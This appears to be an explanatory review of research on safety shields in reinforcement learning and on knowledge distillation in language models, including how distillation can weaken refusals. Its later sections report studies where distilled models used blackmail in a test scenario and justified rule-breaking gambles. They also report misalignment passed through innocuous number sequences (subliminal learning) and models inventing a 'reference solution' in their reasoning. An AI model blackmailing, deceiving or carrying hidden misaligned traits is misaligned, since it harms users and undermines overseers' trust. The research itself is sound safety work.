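The shield was fully active for the first 1,000 training episodes. The researchers then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. If the shield does not block an unsafe action, the action takes effect and the agent can receive the negative reward. The figures below are averages across the six tasks for 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

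| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |

Even a sudden switch-off led to fewer violations than training without a shield, the opposite of what happened in the snake games. This is probably partly because these agents kept learning after the shield was removed, so they could correct their mistakes. The tasks also gave rewards only rarely. In a maze of hidden traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it lasted long enough to reach the exit. The shield helped the agent find a successful route, and any route that reaches the exit also avoids the traps.

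The results for fading are strong, but the tasks were very small (one has 270 possible states). In the experiments that tracked reward after the shield was switched off, the agents kept a *state estimator*, which lists the states they could currently be in. The shield blocks actions based on the same list, so part of the safety system was still in use.

Fading also requires some real violations during training, which are acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a physical machine. Carr and colleagues suggest fading for cases where the shield is too cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous.

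### A safety prompt used only in training

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a similar structure. The researchers trained VibeThinker-3B, a small language model designed for mathematical reasoning, to refuse harmful requests. During training, every request came with an instruction to assess it and refuse if it was harmful. The researchers left this instruction out of the final test because people who download an open model may not use it.

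The instruction makes safe answers more common but, unlike a shield, does not block harmful ones. When the model produced a harmful answer, it received a low reward. Without the instruction, a model might answer a difficult request unsafely every time, and training would have no better answer to reinforce.

On 200 harmful requests with no safety instruction, the original model gave unsafe responses 15.4% of the time. The paper's preferred method reduced this to 9.9%. This method tries small random changes to the model's weights, moves towards those that score well, and limits how far the weights can drift from their starting values. Without that limit, the rate was 13.8%. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, used the same instruction and scoring rules but left the rate almost unchanged at 15.2%.

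Each result comes from a single training run, and GRPO used a different set of training requests. All three methods trained with the instruction, so the experiment does not show whether including it helped. The requests and the way the model generated its answers also differed between the checks with the instruction and the final test without it. So the drop to 9.9% is evidence that the model became safer even without the instruction, but it does not measure how much safety the model lost when the instruction was removed.

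### Whose safety was it?

*Who Earns the Safety?* (Wang, June 2026) presents a way to measure how much a policy depends on its protection. The policies control the heating in simulated buildings. Each command passes through two layers. The first uses a barrier function to keep the temperature comfortable. The second, a runtime guard, prevents combinations of settings unlike those in past safe operation. If $\tilde{u}$ is the policy's command, $u^P$ the command after the first layer and $u$ the one finally carried out, the corrections are

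$$c_{\text{barrier}} = \lVert u^P - \tilde{u} \rVert, \qquad c_{\text{guard}} = \lVert u - u^P \rVert.$$

Recording each layer's corrections separately shows how much each one contributed. For a policy trained only to copy past commands, the runtime guard made 85% of the total correction. Wang also trained policies with a limit on how much they could rely on the barrier layer, then tested them with the runtime guard switched off.

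One of the policies, an ordinary neural network with about 6,900 parameters, had seemed to benefit from this training. With the guard on, its total correction fell from 0.59 to 0.23. With the guard off, its reported energy use rose from 586 kilowatt-hours to 2.6 million, which is physically absurd. Its training had relied on a second network to predict energy use, and the policy had found settings for which the prediction was badly wrong, which the guard had been blocking.

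A much smaller policy, based on a simulated quantum circuit with about 400 parameters, remained stable without the guard. Its commands also led to smaller predicted temperature violations than those of the same design trained without the limit. Wang concludes that this policy had learned to be safe, but the barrier layer was still correcting its commands during the test, so the result shows only that the policy could work without one of its two layers.

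With both layers on, the average temperature violation was higher after correction than before it for all six learned policies, so the corrections cannot simply be counted as accidents prevented. The study was also small, covering two simulated buildings, with five training runs and 60 test episodes for each method.

### Keeping the shield

Much recent work avoids the problem by keeping the filter on after training, as developers of commercial driverless cars do with their runtime guards. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained through a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety limits. The proof requires the same filter to stay on when the policy is deployed.

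*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies this idea to robots that compete against each other. Each robot trains with the filter it will keep, so it learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections that an opponent could exploit. In *FAITH* (2026), the policy's reward contains no safety term, and the filter handles safety both in training and in use. The policy therefore doesn't have to trade safety against performance, but its reward would not discourage dangerous actions if someone later removed the filter.

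## A reasoning model taught by a copy that has the answer

A language model can serve as its own teacher during training. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the teacher and the student start as copies of the same model, but the student receives only a problem, while the teacher also receives extra text, such as a worked solution. The finished model receives only the problem, so developers remove the extra text after training rather than a larger network.

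### How the training works

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, call their version OPSD. Each round has four steps:

1. The student receives a problem, such as finding the derivative of $3x^2 + 2x - 5$ at $x = 2$, and writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher receives the same problem, the reference solution (the derivative is $6x + 2$, so the answer is 14) and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way.
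3. The program passes the student's attempt through the teacher. At every position, the teacher gives a probability for each token that could come next, but it writes nothing itself.
4. Training adjusts the student to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher does not change.

The loss is the average mismatch over the attempt:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, s, y_{<n})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)\right].$$

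Here $x$ is the problem, $s$ the solution, $y$ the student's attempt and $y_{<n}$ the part of the attempt before position $n$. Only the teacher's probabilities $p_T$ depend on $s$.

The method is popular because it takes little compute. GRPO, the usual reinforcement learning method for mathematics, has a model attempt each problem several times and rewards the attempts that reach the right answer. When all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the problem. With OPSD, it learns from every token of a single short attempt. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Fifty training steps took 0.66 hours of processor time with OPSD and 114 hours with GRPO. Average accuracy afterwards was about the same, at 38.0% with OPSD and 37.1% with GRPO.

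*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces a closely related method called SDPO. Its teacher receives feedback on the student's attempt, such as the error message from a program that crashed. In one example, the student wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was that $n$ should be left out. Given this feedback, the teacher assigned lower probabilities to the few tokens responsible for the mistake, without having seen a corrected program. When the only feedback is pass or fail, the teacher receives one of the student's own successful attempts at the same problem. SDPO also updates its teacher gradually as the student changes.

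In its first tests, SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 41.2% to 80.9% on chemistry questions in five hours, compared with 74.5% for GRPO. The answers also became much shorter, which looked like a further benefit.

### Correct examples that made a model worse

In mathematics, shorter answers came with lower scores. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traced the lower scores to how a model writes when it already has the solution.

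They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and chose 100 problems that it solved in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts. They then gave it different amounts of help and counted how often it used ten words that express doubt or a change of course, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

| Text supplied with the problem | Score | Average length in tokens | Hesitation words per answer |
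|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote earlier with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The model is given the answer, so its score of 0.98 is unsurprising, and the change in its style matters more. It uses fewer hesitation words partly because its answers are shorter, but the rate of these words also fell, from 14 to under 5 per 1,000 tokens.

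Kim and colleagues next trained one copy of the model on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view, and another on 800 correct answers the model had written unaided. The figures below are the two copies' scores on four sets of competition-style problems, which they attempted without help. AIME24, for example, contains 30 problems from a 2024 American competition.

| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
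|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Trained on unaided answers | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Trained on answers written with the solution in view | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Checking the examples for correct answers would not have revealed the problem. A model with a solution in its prompt can go straight to the right method and has no reason to look for mistakes. A student that copies this style on a new problem commits to its first idea, which may be wrong. However, the experiment does not separate the effect of hesitation from the effect of length, because the aided answers averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unaided ones about 12,000.

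Those students learned from finished examples, but on-policy training did not prevent the damage either. When the teacher's prompt included the full solution, SDPO lowered the same model's AIME24 score by about 40% and its AMC23 score by about 15%, while GRPO raised both slightly. Removing the reasoning from the teacher's copy of the solution made the drops smaller but did not eliminate them.

The damage could also go unnoticed during training. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the shortened solution, it scored about as well on the training problems as a model trained with GRPO, but its AIME24 score kept falling.

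Updating the teacher made the problem worse, because a copy of the more confident student was a more confident teacher, which made the next student more confident still. Keeping the original teacher throughout gave better results.

To test whether the missing hesitation words caused any of the decline, Kim and colleagues trained a model with GRPO and penalised it whenever it used one of the ten words, even in a correct answer. Its answers became shorter and its scores fell, though by less than with SDPO. Suppressing these words is therefore enough to lower scores, but it explains only part of SDPO's effect, either because models also express doubt in other ways or because the teacher changes more than expressions of doubt.

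### Why chemistry improved

The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six types of question, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight. Developers train on 90% of the questions and test on the rest, so a test question usually differs from the training questions only in its details. A model that has learned the procedure for each type has little need to reconsider its approach. The mathematics training set has about 14,000 distinct problems, and the tests include kinds of problems that are not in it.

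Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the number of mathematics problems used in training. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on them, with answers as little as one-eighth as long. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On AIME24 and MATH500, which were new to the model, SDPO did worst after training on the fewest problems, and scored below the original model even after training on the full set. SDPO can therefore produce large gains on familiar problems while making a model worse at new ones. The number of problems and their variety rose together, so we can't tell from this experiment which mattered more.

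### Confidence without the evidence

The teacher's confident writing is justified because it has the solution, but the student learns to write the same way without having it. This is a safety problem because a model that rarely reconsiders is more likely to follow a wrong line of reasoning to the end, and a person checking the answer loses a sign that something may be wrong. Kim and colleagues warn that such training may produce more incorrect answers with unwarranted confidence. They counted words and scored answers but did not measure how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

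Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, describes a model trained with a fully informed teacher. Working alone after training, the model justified a step by referring to a "reference solution", although its prompt contained none. A reader might think the model had checked its answer against one.

### A student that stopped looking closer

In *Look Before You LEAP*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured unwarranted confidence more directly, in models that answer questions about images. The answer often depends on a small detail, such as the lettering on a distant sign. In this kind of training, the student receives the whole image and the teacher receives an enlarged crop of the relevant part. That part makes up about 1% of the student's visual input and 68% of the teacher's. On multiple-choice questions, the crop alone raised the original model's accuracy from 50.6% to 77.2%.

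Dai and colleagues tested students from four published versions of the method, all based on the same 4-billion-parameter model. Training had raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 70.5% to between 76.8% and 80.5%. But the students agreed with false statements about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model, which agreed with 35% of them. When the researchers hid the relevant part of the image, the students were also much less likely than the original model to decline to answer.

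The original model had a tool for zooming in on an image and used it on every question in this test. The students used it on 7% to 59% of the questions. When free to decide whether to zoom, the original model gained 9.5 points from having the tool, while the students lost 2 to 7 points.

Like the informed driver at the parked van, the teacher never demonstrates looking closer, because it starts with the enlarged view. Here, though, the student could have obtained everything the teacher had, since the crop came from the student's own image and a single zoom would have reproduced it.

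The researchers' remedy, LEAP, trains three decisions separately:

- **When to look.** The student answers each training question several times without zooming. Training makes it more likely to zoom on the questions where those answers fail most often.
- **Where to look.** The student earns a reward for choosing a region that overlaps with the teacher's crop.
- **What to answer.** The student learns from the teacher's probabilities, as before.

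With all three parts of the training, the student zoomed on 87% of questions. It zoomed on 13% when trained only on the answers, 33% when the reward for where to look was added, and 2% when the training on when to look was added instead. Dai and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers instead of overlap. The student then often zoomed in on the wrong place and answered from the full image. In 54% of its correct answers after zooming, the zoom had missed the relevant detail, compared with 18% under LEAP.

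LEAP raised average accuracy to 82.2%, but much of the overconfidence remained. The student still agreed with false statements 10 points more often than the original model did, and it declined to answer 35.5 points less often when the relevant detail was hidden.

### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

Zooming lets the student obtain the teacher's information. When the student has no comparable way to get it, the teacher's success may be a poor guide to what the student can learn. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) prove in *PAST* that even a teacher that always succeeds can leave its student unchanged.

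Suppose the task is to write three bits, and a checker accepts only 000 and 111. The student chooses each bit by a fair coin toss, so it succeeds one-quarter of the time. The teacher sees the student's finished string and writes the student's last bit at every position, so it always succeeds. For example, the teacher writes 000 if the student wrote 010, and 111 if the student wrote 011.

In training, the student has to match the teacher at each position using only the bits before that position. As in the driving example, the best it can do is match the teacher's average behaviour over all the cases it cannot tell apart.

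| Bits written so far | Possible complete attempts | Teacher's bit in each case | Average probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All eight strings | 0 in four, 1 in four | 1/2 |
| 0 | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 010, 011 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |

The other starting bits give the same result. The teacher's average is one-half everywhere, which the student already matches, so training changes nothing and the student still succeeds one-quarter of the time. With $T$ bits, the student's success rate is $2^{1-T}$, or about 0.2% for ten bits, while the teacher succeeds every time.

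A teacher that chose its first bit at random and then repeated the previous bit would also succeed every time. Its rule uses nothing hidden, so a student could copy it perfectly. Feng and colleagues give a general condition that distinguishes the two teachers. Let $h$ be what the student has received and written so far, $p(a \mid h)$ its probability of choosing token $a$ next, and $\bar{q}(a \mid h)$ the teacher's average probability of doing so. Let $Q(h,a)$ be the chance that the student goes on to succeed by itself after choosing $a$. A small step towards the teacher's average helps if

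$$\sum_a \big(\bar{q}(a \mid h) - p(a \mid h)\big)\,Q(h,a)$$

is positive on average over the positions the student reaches. After a first bit of 0, another 0 gives the student a one-half chance of success and a 1 gives it none. The teacher that repeats bits favours the 0, so the sum is positive. For the teacher that uses the last bit, $\bar{q}$ equals $p$ and the sum is zero.

The example depends on a teacher that receives the student's whole attempt, which an ordinary OPSD teacher does not. The effects of a real solution are also unlikely to cancel so neatly. But the proof rules out using the teacher's success rate as evidence that the student will improve.

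Feng and colleagues' method, also called PAST, gives the teacher both the reference solution and the student's complete attempt, and trains the teacher as well. After a failed attempt, it trains the teacher to reach the right answer while staying close to what the student would write. After a correct attempt, it trains the teacher to leave the student's behaviour unchanged. On three mathematics competitions, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 48.4%, compared with 42.8% for OPSD and 38.6% before training. Either change alone, giving the teacher the attempt or training it, improved on OPSD by less than one point. A 4-billion-parameter student scored only 0.8 points higher than with OPSD, in the single run reported.

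### Does the solution matter?

OPSD sometimes works even though the teacher's knowledge may not reach the student. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, argue that the teacher mainly changes how long the student reasons, and that OPSD's gains come from moving the student away from the teacher.

The reason is a detail of the original method. Zhao and colleagues found that words of style produced much larger mismatches than mathematical ones, so they capped how much each possible token could add to the loss. Suppose only "so" and "wait" can come next. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the student gives each 0.5. Each token adds $q\ln(q/p)$ to the loss, where $q$ is the teacher's probability and $p$ the student's:

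$$\text{so: } 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} \approx 0.109, \qquad \text{wait: } 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx -0.089.$$

A cap of 0.05 replaces the first number with 0.05, after which a small change in the student's probability for "so" no longer affects that term. The term for "wait" still falls as the student's probability for "wait" rises, so training raises that probability. By He and colleagues' formula, the update is the same as one with a target of 0.7 for "wait", although the teacher gives it only 0.4. Hossain and colleagues independently proved that the cap reverses the direction for the affected tokens. In their tests, a cap of 0.05 removed at least 94% of the part of the mismatch that would have moved the student towards the teacher's preferred tokens.

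Experiments by He and colleagues fit this explanation. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained without a cap moved closer to its teacher. Its answers shrank from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens, and its AIME24 score fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. With a very small cap, an 8-billion-parameter model moved away from its teacher. Its answers grew from 5,800 to about 13,200 tokens, and its score rose from 26.3% to 49.6%.

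They then trained students to move away from the teacher, and the 8-billion-parameter model reached 73.8%. It still reached 71.5% when the teacher had the solution to a different problem. But in the strongest version, the reasoning eventually grew so long that every answer hit the 32,000-token limit before finishing, and scores fell to zero.

These gains probably come largely from abilities the models already had. Qwen3 models can run with or without an extended reasoning mode, and He and colleagues kept it off throughout. Li and colleagues found that turning it on, without further training, raised three Qwen3 models' average score on four competitions from 15.8% to 53.5%. Moving away from the teacher may therefore have brought back a style of reasoning the models had already learned.

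The same setting can make a solution look useful when it is not. Li and colleagues trained students with the reasoning mode off, using teachers with it on, then tested the students with it on. Average scores rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when the teachers had a solution and to 55.4% when they did not. When the modes matched, a full solution raised the average score across five models by 0.9 points with short training attempts and lowered it by 1.0 with longer ones. Solutions to unrelated problems lowered it by 0.7 and 1.0 points, respectively. In a separate test on Qwen3-1.7B, students scored 34% before training, 40% after training with teachers that had the right answer, and 41% to 42% with teachers that had only a wrong final answer.

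Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, found evidence that the content of the solution shown to the teacher does matter, even when its conclusion is wrong. They gave a 4-billion-parameter teacher solutions written by a much larger model. Correct and incorrect solutions both raised the student's average mathematics score by 1.95 points. On problems with images, correct solutions raised the score by 3.7 points and incorrect ones by 3.0. Correct solutions written by the small model gave only about 1 point, so something in the larger model's reasoning seems to have helped.

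They also compared the directions in which different solutions would shift the student's probabilities at the start of training. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, two correct solutions to a text problem scored 0.89, a correct and an incorrect one 0.86, and solutions to two different problems 0.63. For problems with images, solutions to two different problems scored only 0.34. A wrong solution often contains many sound steps, especially here, because the larger model had also solved each of these problems correctly at least once. Also, 69% of the student's attempts reached the length limit before giving an answer, so a wrong conclusion had little chance to do harm.

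The solution clearly helps the teacher. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment with unfinished attempts, a teacher with the right solution rescued far more failed attempts than the student could, while an unrelated solution did not help. The dispute is over how much of this advantage reaches the student, and a further test by He and colleagues suggests that giving the teacher solutions can make the student worse. They taught a 1.7-billion-parameter model using a stronger, 4-billion-parameter one. The student averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks when the teacher had only the problems, and 51.2% when it also had the solutions.

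### Limiting what the teacher passes on

Zhang's remedy is to use one teacher with the first half of the solution and another with all of it. The target for the student starts from the half-informed teacher and adds an adjustable share, $\lambda$, of the difference between the two:

$$\log q_\lambda = \log q_{\text{half}} + \lambda\,\big(\log q_{\text{full}} - \log q_{\text{half}}\big) - C,$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\lambda = 0$ the student learns only from the half-informed teacher, and with $\lambda = 1$ only from the fully informed one. The method reduced cases in which the student jumped ahead to something its own reasoning did not yet support by 21.7%. Its average score on reasoning tasks was 2.3 points higher than with the fully informed teacher.

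Hossain and colleagues instead change which attempts the student learns from. About 70% of OPSD's training attempts never reach a correct answer, and the teacher relies most on hidden information in those attempts. Their method, OASIS, has the student make eight attempts at each problem and trains only on the shortest correct one. The teacher usually receives another of the student's attempts, often a failed one, instead of the reference solution. As the model grew from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, OPSD's average gain fell from 3.05 points to 0.14, while the gain from OASIS stayed between 3.2 and 3.8. The extra attempts require more computation, and the student learns nothing from problems it never solves.

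Many of these improvements are small compared with the noise in the tests. Robert and Qader point out that one question on a 30-question competition is worth more than three points, and that scores can differ by up to 15 points between two runs of the same model. They recommend averaging over repeated runs and comparing against a teacher that receives random text or no text. They also recommend testing models outside the Qwen family, because even random training signals have raised the scores of Qwen models.

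## Small language models trained on a larger model's outputs

Self-distillation uses two copies of one model, but more often the teacher is a separate, larger language model. Large models usually have safety training, which teaches them to refuse requests for help with things like crime or self-harm. Developers may hope that the student also learns this judgement.

The training loss does not ensure that it will. If $d(x)$ is the share of the training data that consists of prompt $x$, the student minimises

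$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_x d(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for each possible answer. A prompt that never appears in training has $d(x) = 0$, so the student's answer to it has no effect on the loss. A student that copies its teacher perfectly on recipes and spreadsheets could refuse every harmful request or none of them. What it does depends on its starting weights and on how the changes it learned from other prompts carry over.

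### Harmless data that weakened refusals

Many students have already had safety training, and distillation can undo it. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained three students of 2 to 3 billion parameters, each with a teacher of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the same family. They used a public data set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions. Half of the loss came from matching the data set's answers and half from matching the teacher's probabilities.

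Chat models normally receive text with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The researchers also trained some students with these markers and others without them. All the tests below included the markers, as normal use would. The figures are the share of harmful requests each student complied with.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | Trained without markers | Trained with markers |
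|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Much of this damage also occurred without a teacher. When the students trained with markers on the data set's answers alone, Gemma complied with 53.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests and Qwen with 31.9% of the HarmBench requests, about the same as with distillation. Only Llama complied with far more HarmBench requests with a teacher (39.8%) than without one (22.5%).

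Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a chat model's refusals depend partly on the markers, and that training on thousands of harmless chats weakens the connection. Leaving the markers out of training protected the students in the tests above, but it protected them less when the tests also omitted the markers. In tests without markers, Gemma trained without them complied with 41.0% of the SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 19.9% before distillation. The students trained without markers also learned less from the data, so they may have stayed safer partly because they changed less.

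In another test, the teacher and student received different formats. When only the student had the markers, compliance rose by less than 3 percentage points for both models tested. The large increases with markers appeared only when both teacher and student had them. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause of the damage, but they do not fully explain this pattern.

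The researchers also measured each student's *refusal direction*, the difference between its average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. On a scale where 1 means no change, the direction scored 0.53 to 0.75 after training with markers and 0.97 to 0.99 after training without them. A score near 1 did not guarantee refusals. Llama scored 0.97 after training without markers, but its compliance on HarmBench had more than doubled.

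A medical model showed a larger loss. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained Llama 3 8B on 25,000 answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model of about the same size. The questions were harmless, and the training data included no refusals. An automated classifier judged the models' answers to 50 handwritten harmful requests and to 5,000 that another language model generated.

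| Model | Unsafe answers to 50 handwritten requests | Unsafe answers to 5,000 generated requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before this training | 23 (46%) | 47.7% |
| Meditron, the teacher | 33 (66%) | 48.9% |
| Student | 43 (86%) | 65.3% |

The teacher was no safer than the untrained student, so it had little safety to pass on, although the paper presents it as a safe teacher whose safety failed to transfer. The student and teacher received different verdicts on exactly ten of the handwritten requests, and the student gave ten more unsafe answers than the teacher. The student must therefore have answered unsafely on every request where the teacher did, plus ten others, so some of its unsafe behaviour may have come from the teacher.

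The absolute figures should also be read with caution. By a separate measure, the teacher refused 86% of the handwritten requests, so at least 26 of its answers must have been counted as both refusals and unsafe answers. The increase of almost 18 points over the original Llama on the 5,000 requests is more reliable, because the same classifier scored both models and the sample is large.

### Copying refusals and the reasoning behind them

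One remedy is to include harmful requests in the training data, along with the teacher's refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, using about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They trained three students on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini, then tested them on 3,150 new prompts, some in languages not in the training data. The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts.

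None of the students became safer. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the cause was "boundary" answers, in which the teacher discusses a sensitive subject without giving harmful help. Another language model classed 33% of the teacher's responses as boundary answers and 57% as simple refusals. The researchers then repeated the training with only the simple refusals. The results show the share of test prompts that produced unsafe answers.

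| Student | Before training | Trained on all responses | Trained on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's small increase in the middle column could be due to chance, but the increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted over repeated runs. Removing the boundary answers reversed the loss in two students and reduced it in the third. One possible reason is that a boundary answer shows the student how to engage with a dangerous subject but not the judgement that kept the answer safe, so the student sometimes gives unsafe answers. Removing these answers also shrank the training set by about a third or more, which may have contributed to the effect.

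Language ability complicates the measurement of safety. Before training, 87% of Qwen's answers in Swahili were unusable, which kept its rate of unsafe answers low. Training made it somewhat more fluent, and unsafe answers rose by about as much as unusable ones fell. Swahili was not in the training data, so the student had become more fluent in it without learning to refuse.

Copying the teacher's reasoning might transfer more of its judgement than copying its answers. In *deliberative alignment*, a reasoning model receives a request and the written safety rules that apply to it, reasons about the rules, and then answers. An automated grader filters the results. The student then trains on the request, the reasoning and the answer, but not on the text of the rules, so it has to learn to recall them.

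In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested this method with seven teachers and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, but their students were not always safer. The 14-billion-parameter student's score on general tests fell by about half after it learned from a teacher with only 1.5 billion parameters.

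The students were also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang generated eight answers to each harmful request. In a significant fraction of the cases where a student's single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. Testing each request once would therefore be an unreliable way to tell which requests a student can answer safely.

The unsafe answers were closer than the safe ones to what the student would have written before training, in both word probabilities and internal activity. This suggests that the student had learned to reason about safety without fully replacing its earlier behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang used this pattern to choose among the eight answers, keeping the one whose internal activity least resembled the original student's. This reduced unsafe answers by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests, but scores fell by 8% in mathematics and 11% in general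 knowledge. The method also requires running a copy of the original student alongside the trained one, although distillation was supposed to remove the need for a second model at runtime.

### Unwanted traits that survive filtering

Research at Google DeepMind gave a reason to check whether students pick up a teacher's bad habits, even if they often fail to pick up its refusals. The company's interpretability team compared finished Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and *supervised fine-tuning*, which is training on example answers. Both behaved much the same on safety tests, so the example answers seemed to matter more than the later stages of training.

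In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind traced three unwanted traits in Gemini: it expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and used blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and trained it on 10,000 prompts from the open data set behind Olmo 3, another language model. They varied which model's answers it learned from.

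The student doubted the date and used blackmail when it was trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both traits largely disappeared when it was trained on the data set's original answers, which came from two other models. The prompts were identical, so the difference had to come from the answers. Distress fell when the researchers switched to the Olmo prompts, but it hardly depended on which model had answered them.

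The natural remedy is to delete the examples that seem responsible. For date confusion, the team picked out 734 prompts with at least one answer that mentioned a date, and for blackmail, 540 prompts that had led to role-play. The results had the same pattern for both traits.

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Original Olmo answers | Present |
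| Original Olmo answers | Gemini | Absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Present |

Deleting the selected prompts removes the most direct source of the trait, but it leaves the student without examples of how to respond in those situations, so it has to generalise from Gemini's remaining answers. Replacing the selected answers gives the student examples of different behaviour to follow.

The experiments do not show what the remaining answers contain. They may include mild versions of the trait that the filter misses. The student may also learn from many small cues what kind of assistant would write such answers, and adopt the rest of that assistant's character. For blackmail, the important habit seems to have been a readiness to role-play, which a filter for blackmail would not catch.

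An open replication with other companies' models found the same pattern. Nvidia's Nemotron used blackmail in about 5% of runs before training on answers from Google's Gemma 4, and in 26% afterwards. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts from the set of 20,000 left the rate at 26%, while replacing Gemma's answers to them with another model's reduced it to 9%. A second student learned from Gemma 3 to express distress, and doubling the number of deleted examples barely reduced this behavior. Blackmail did not transfer to two smaller students, but at least one of them could not follow the scenario well enough to attempt it.

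Students can also learn a way of justifying bad decisions. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) used a teacher that favoured gambles and sometimes invented reasons why a rule against them did not apply. Three student models from different families learned to do this from its answers. The habit could transfer even when the training dilemmas allowed both the gamble and the safe option, so a filter that looked only for broken rules would have found nothing to remove. The data could still have shown a strong preference for gambling, which the student would have had to justify when a rule prohibited the gamble.

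### Traits carried by numbers

In the most extreme case, the student picks up a trait from training data that has no apparent connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that did not follow a strict format, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student named owls much more often than it had before this training.

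The same thing happened with harmful behaviour. The researchers made a teacher misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write solutions to mathematics problems. A student trained only on the correct solutions with harmless reasoning still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Language models asked to find the hidden traits in the data could not do so reliably.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano influenced another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. This fits a theorem that Cloud and colleagues proved for a teacher and student with the same starting weights. A simplified version shows why the topic of the data does not matter. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small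 changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

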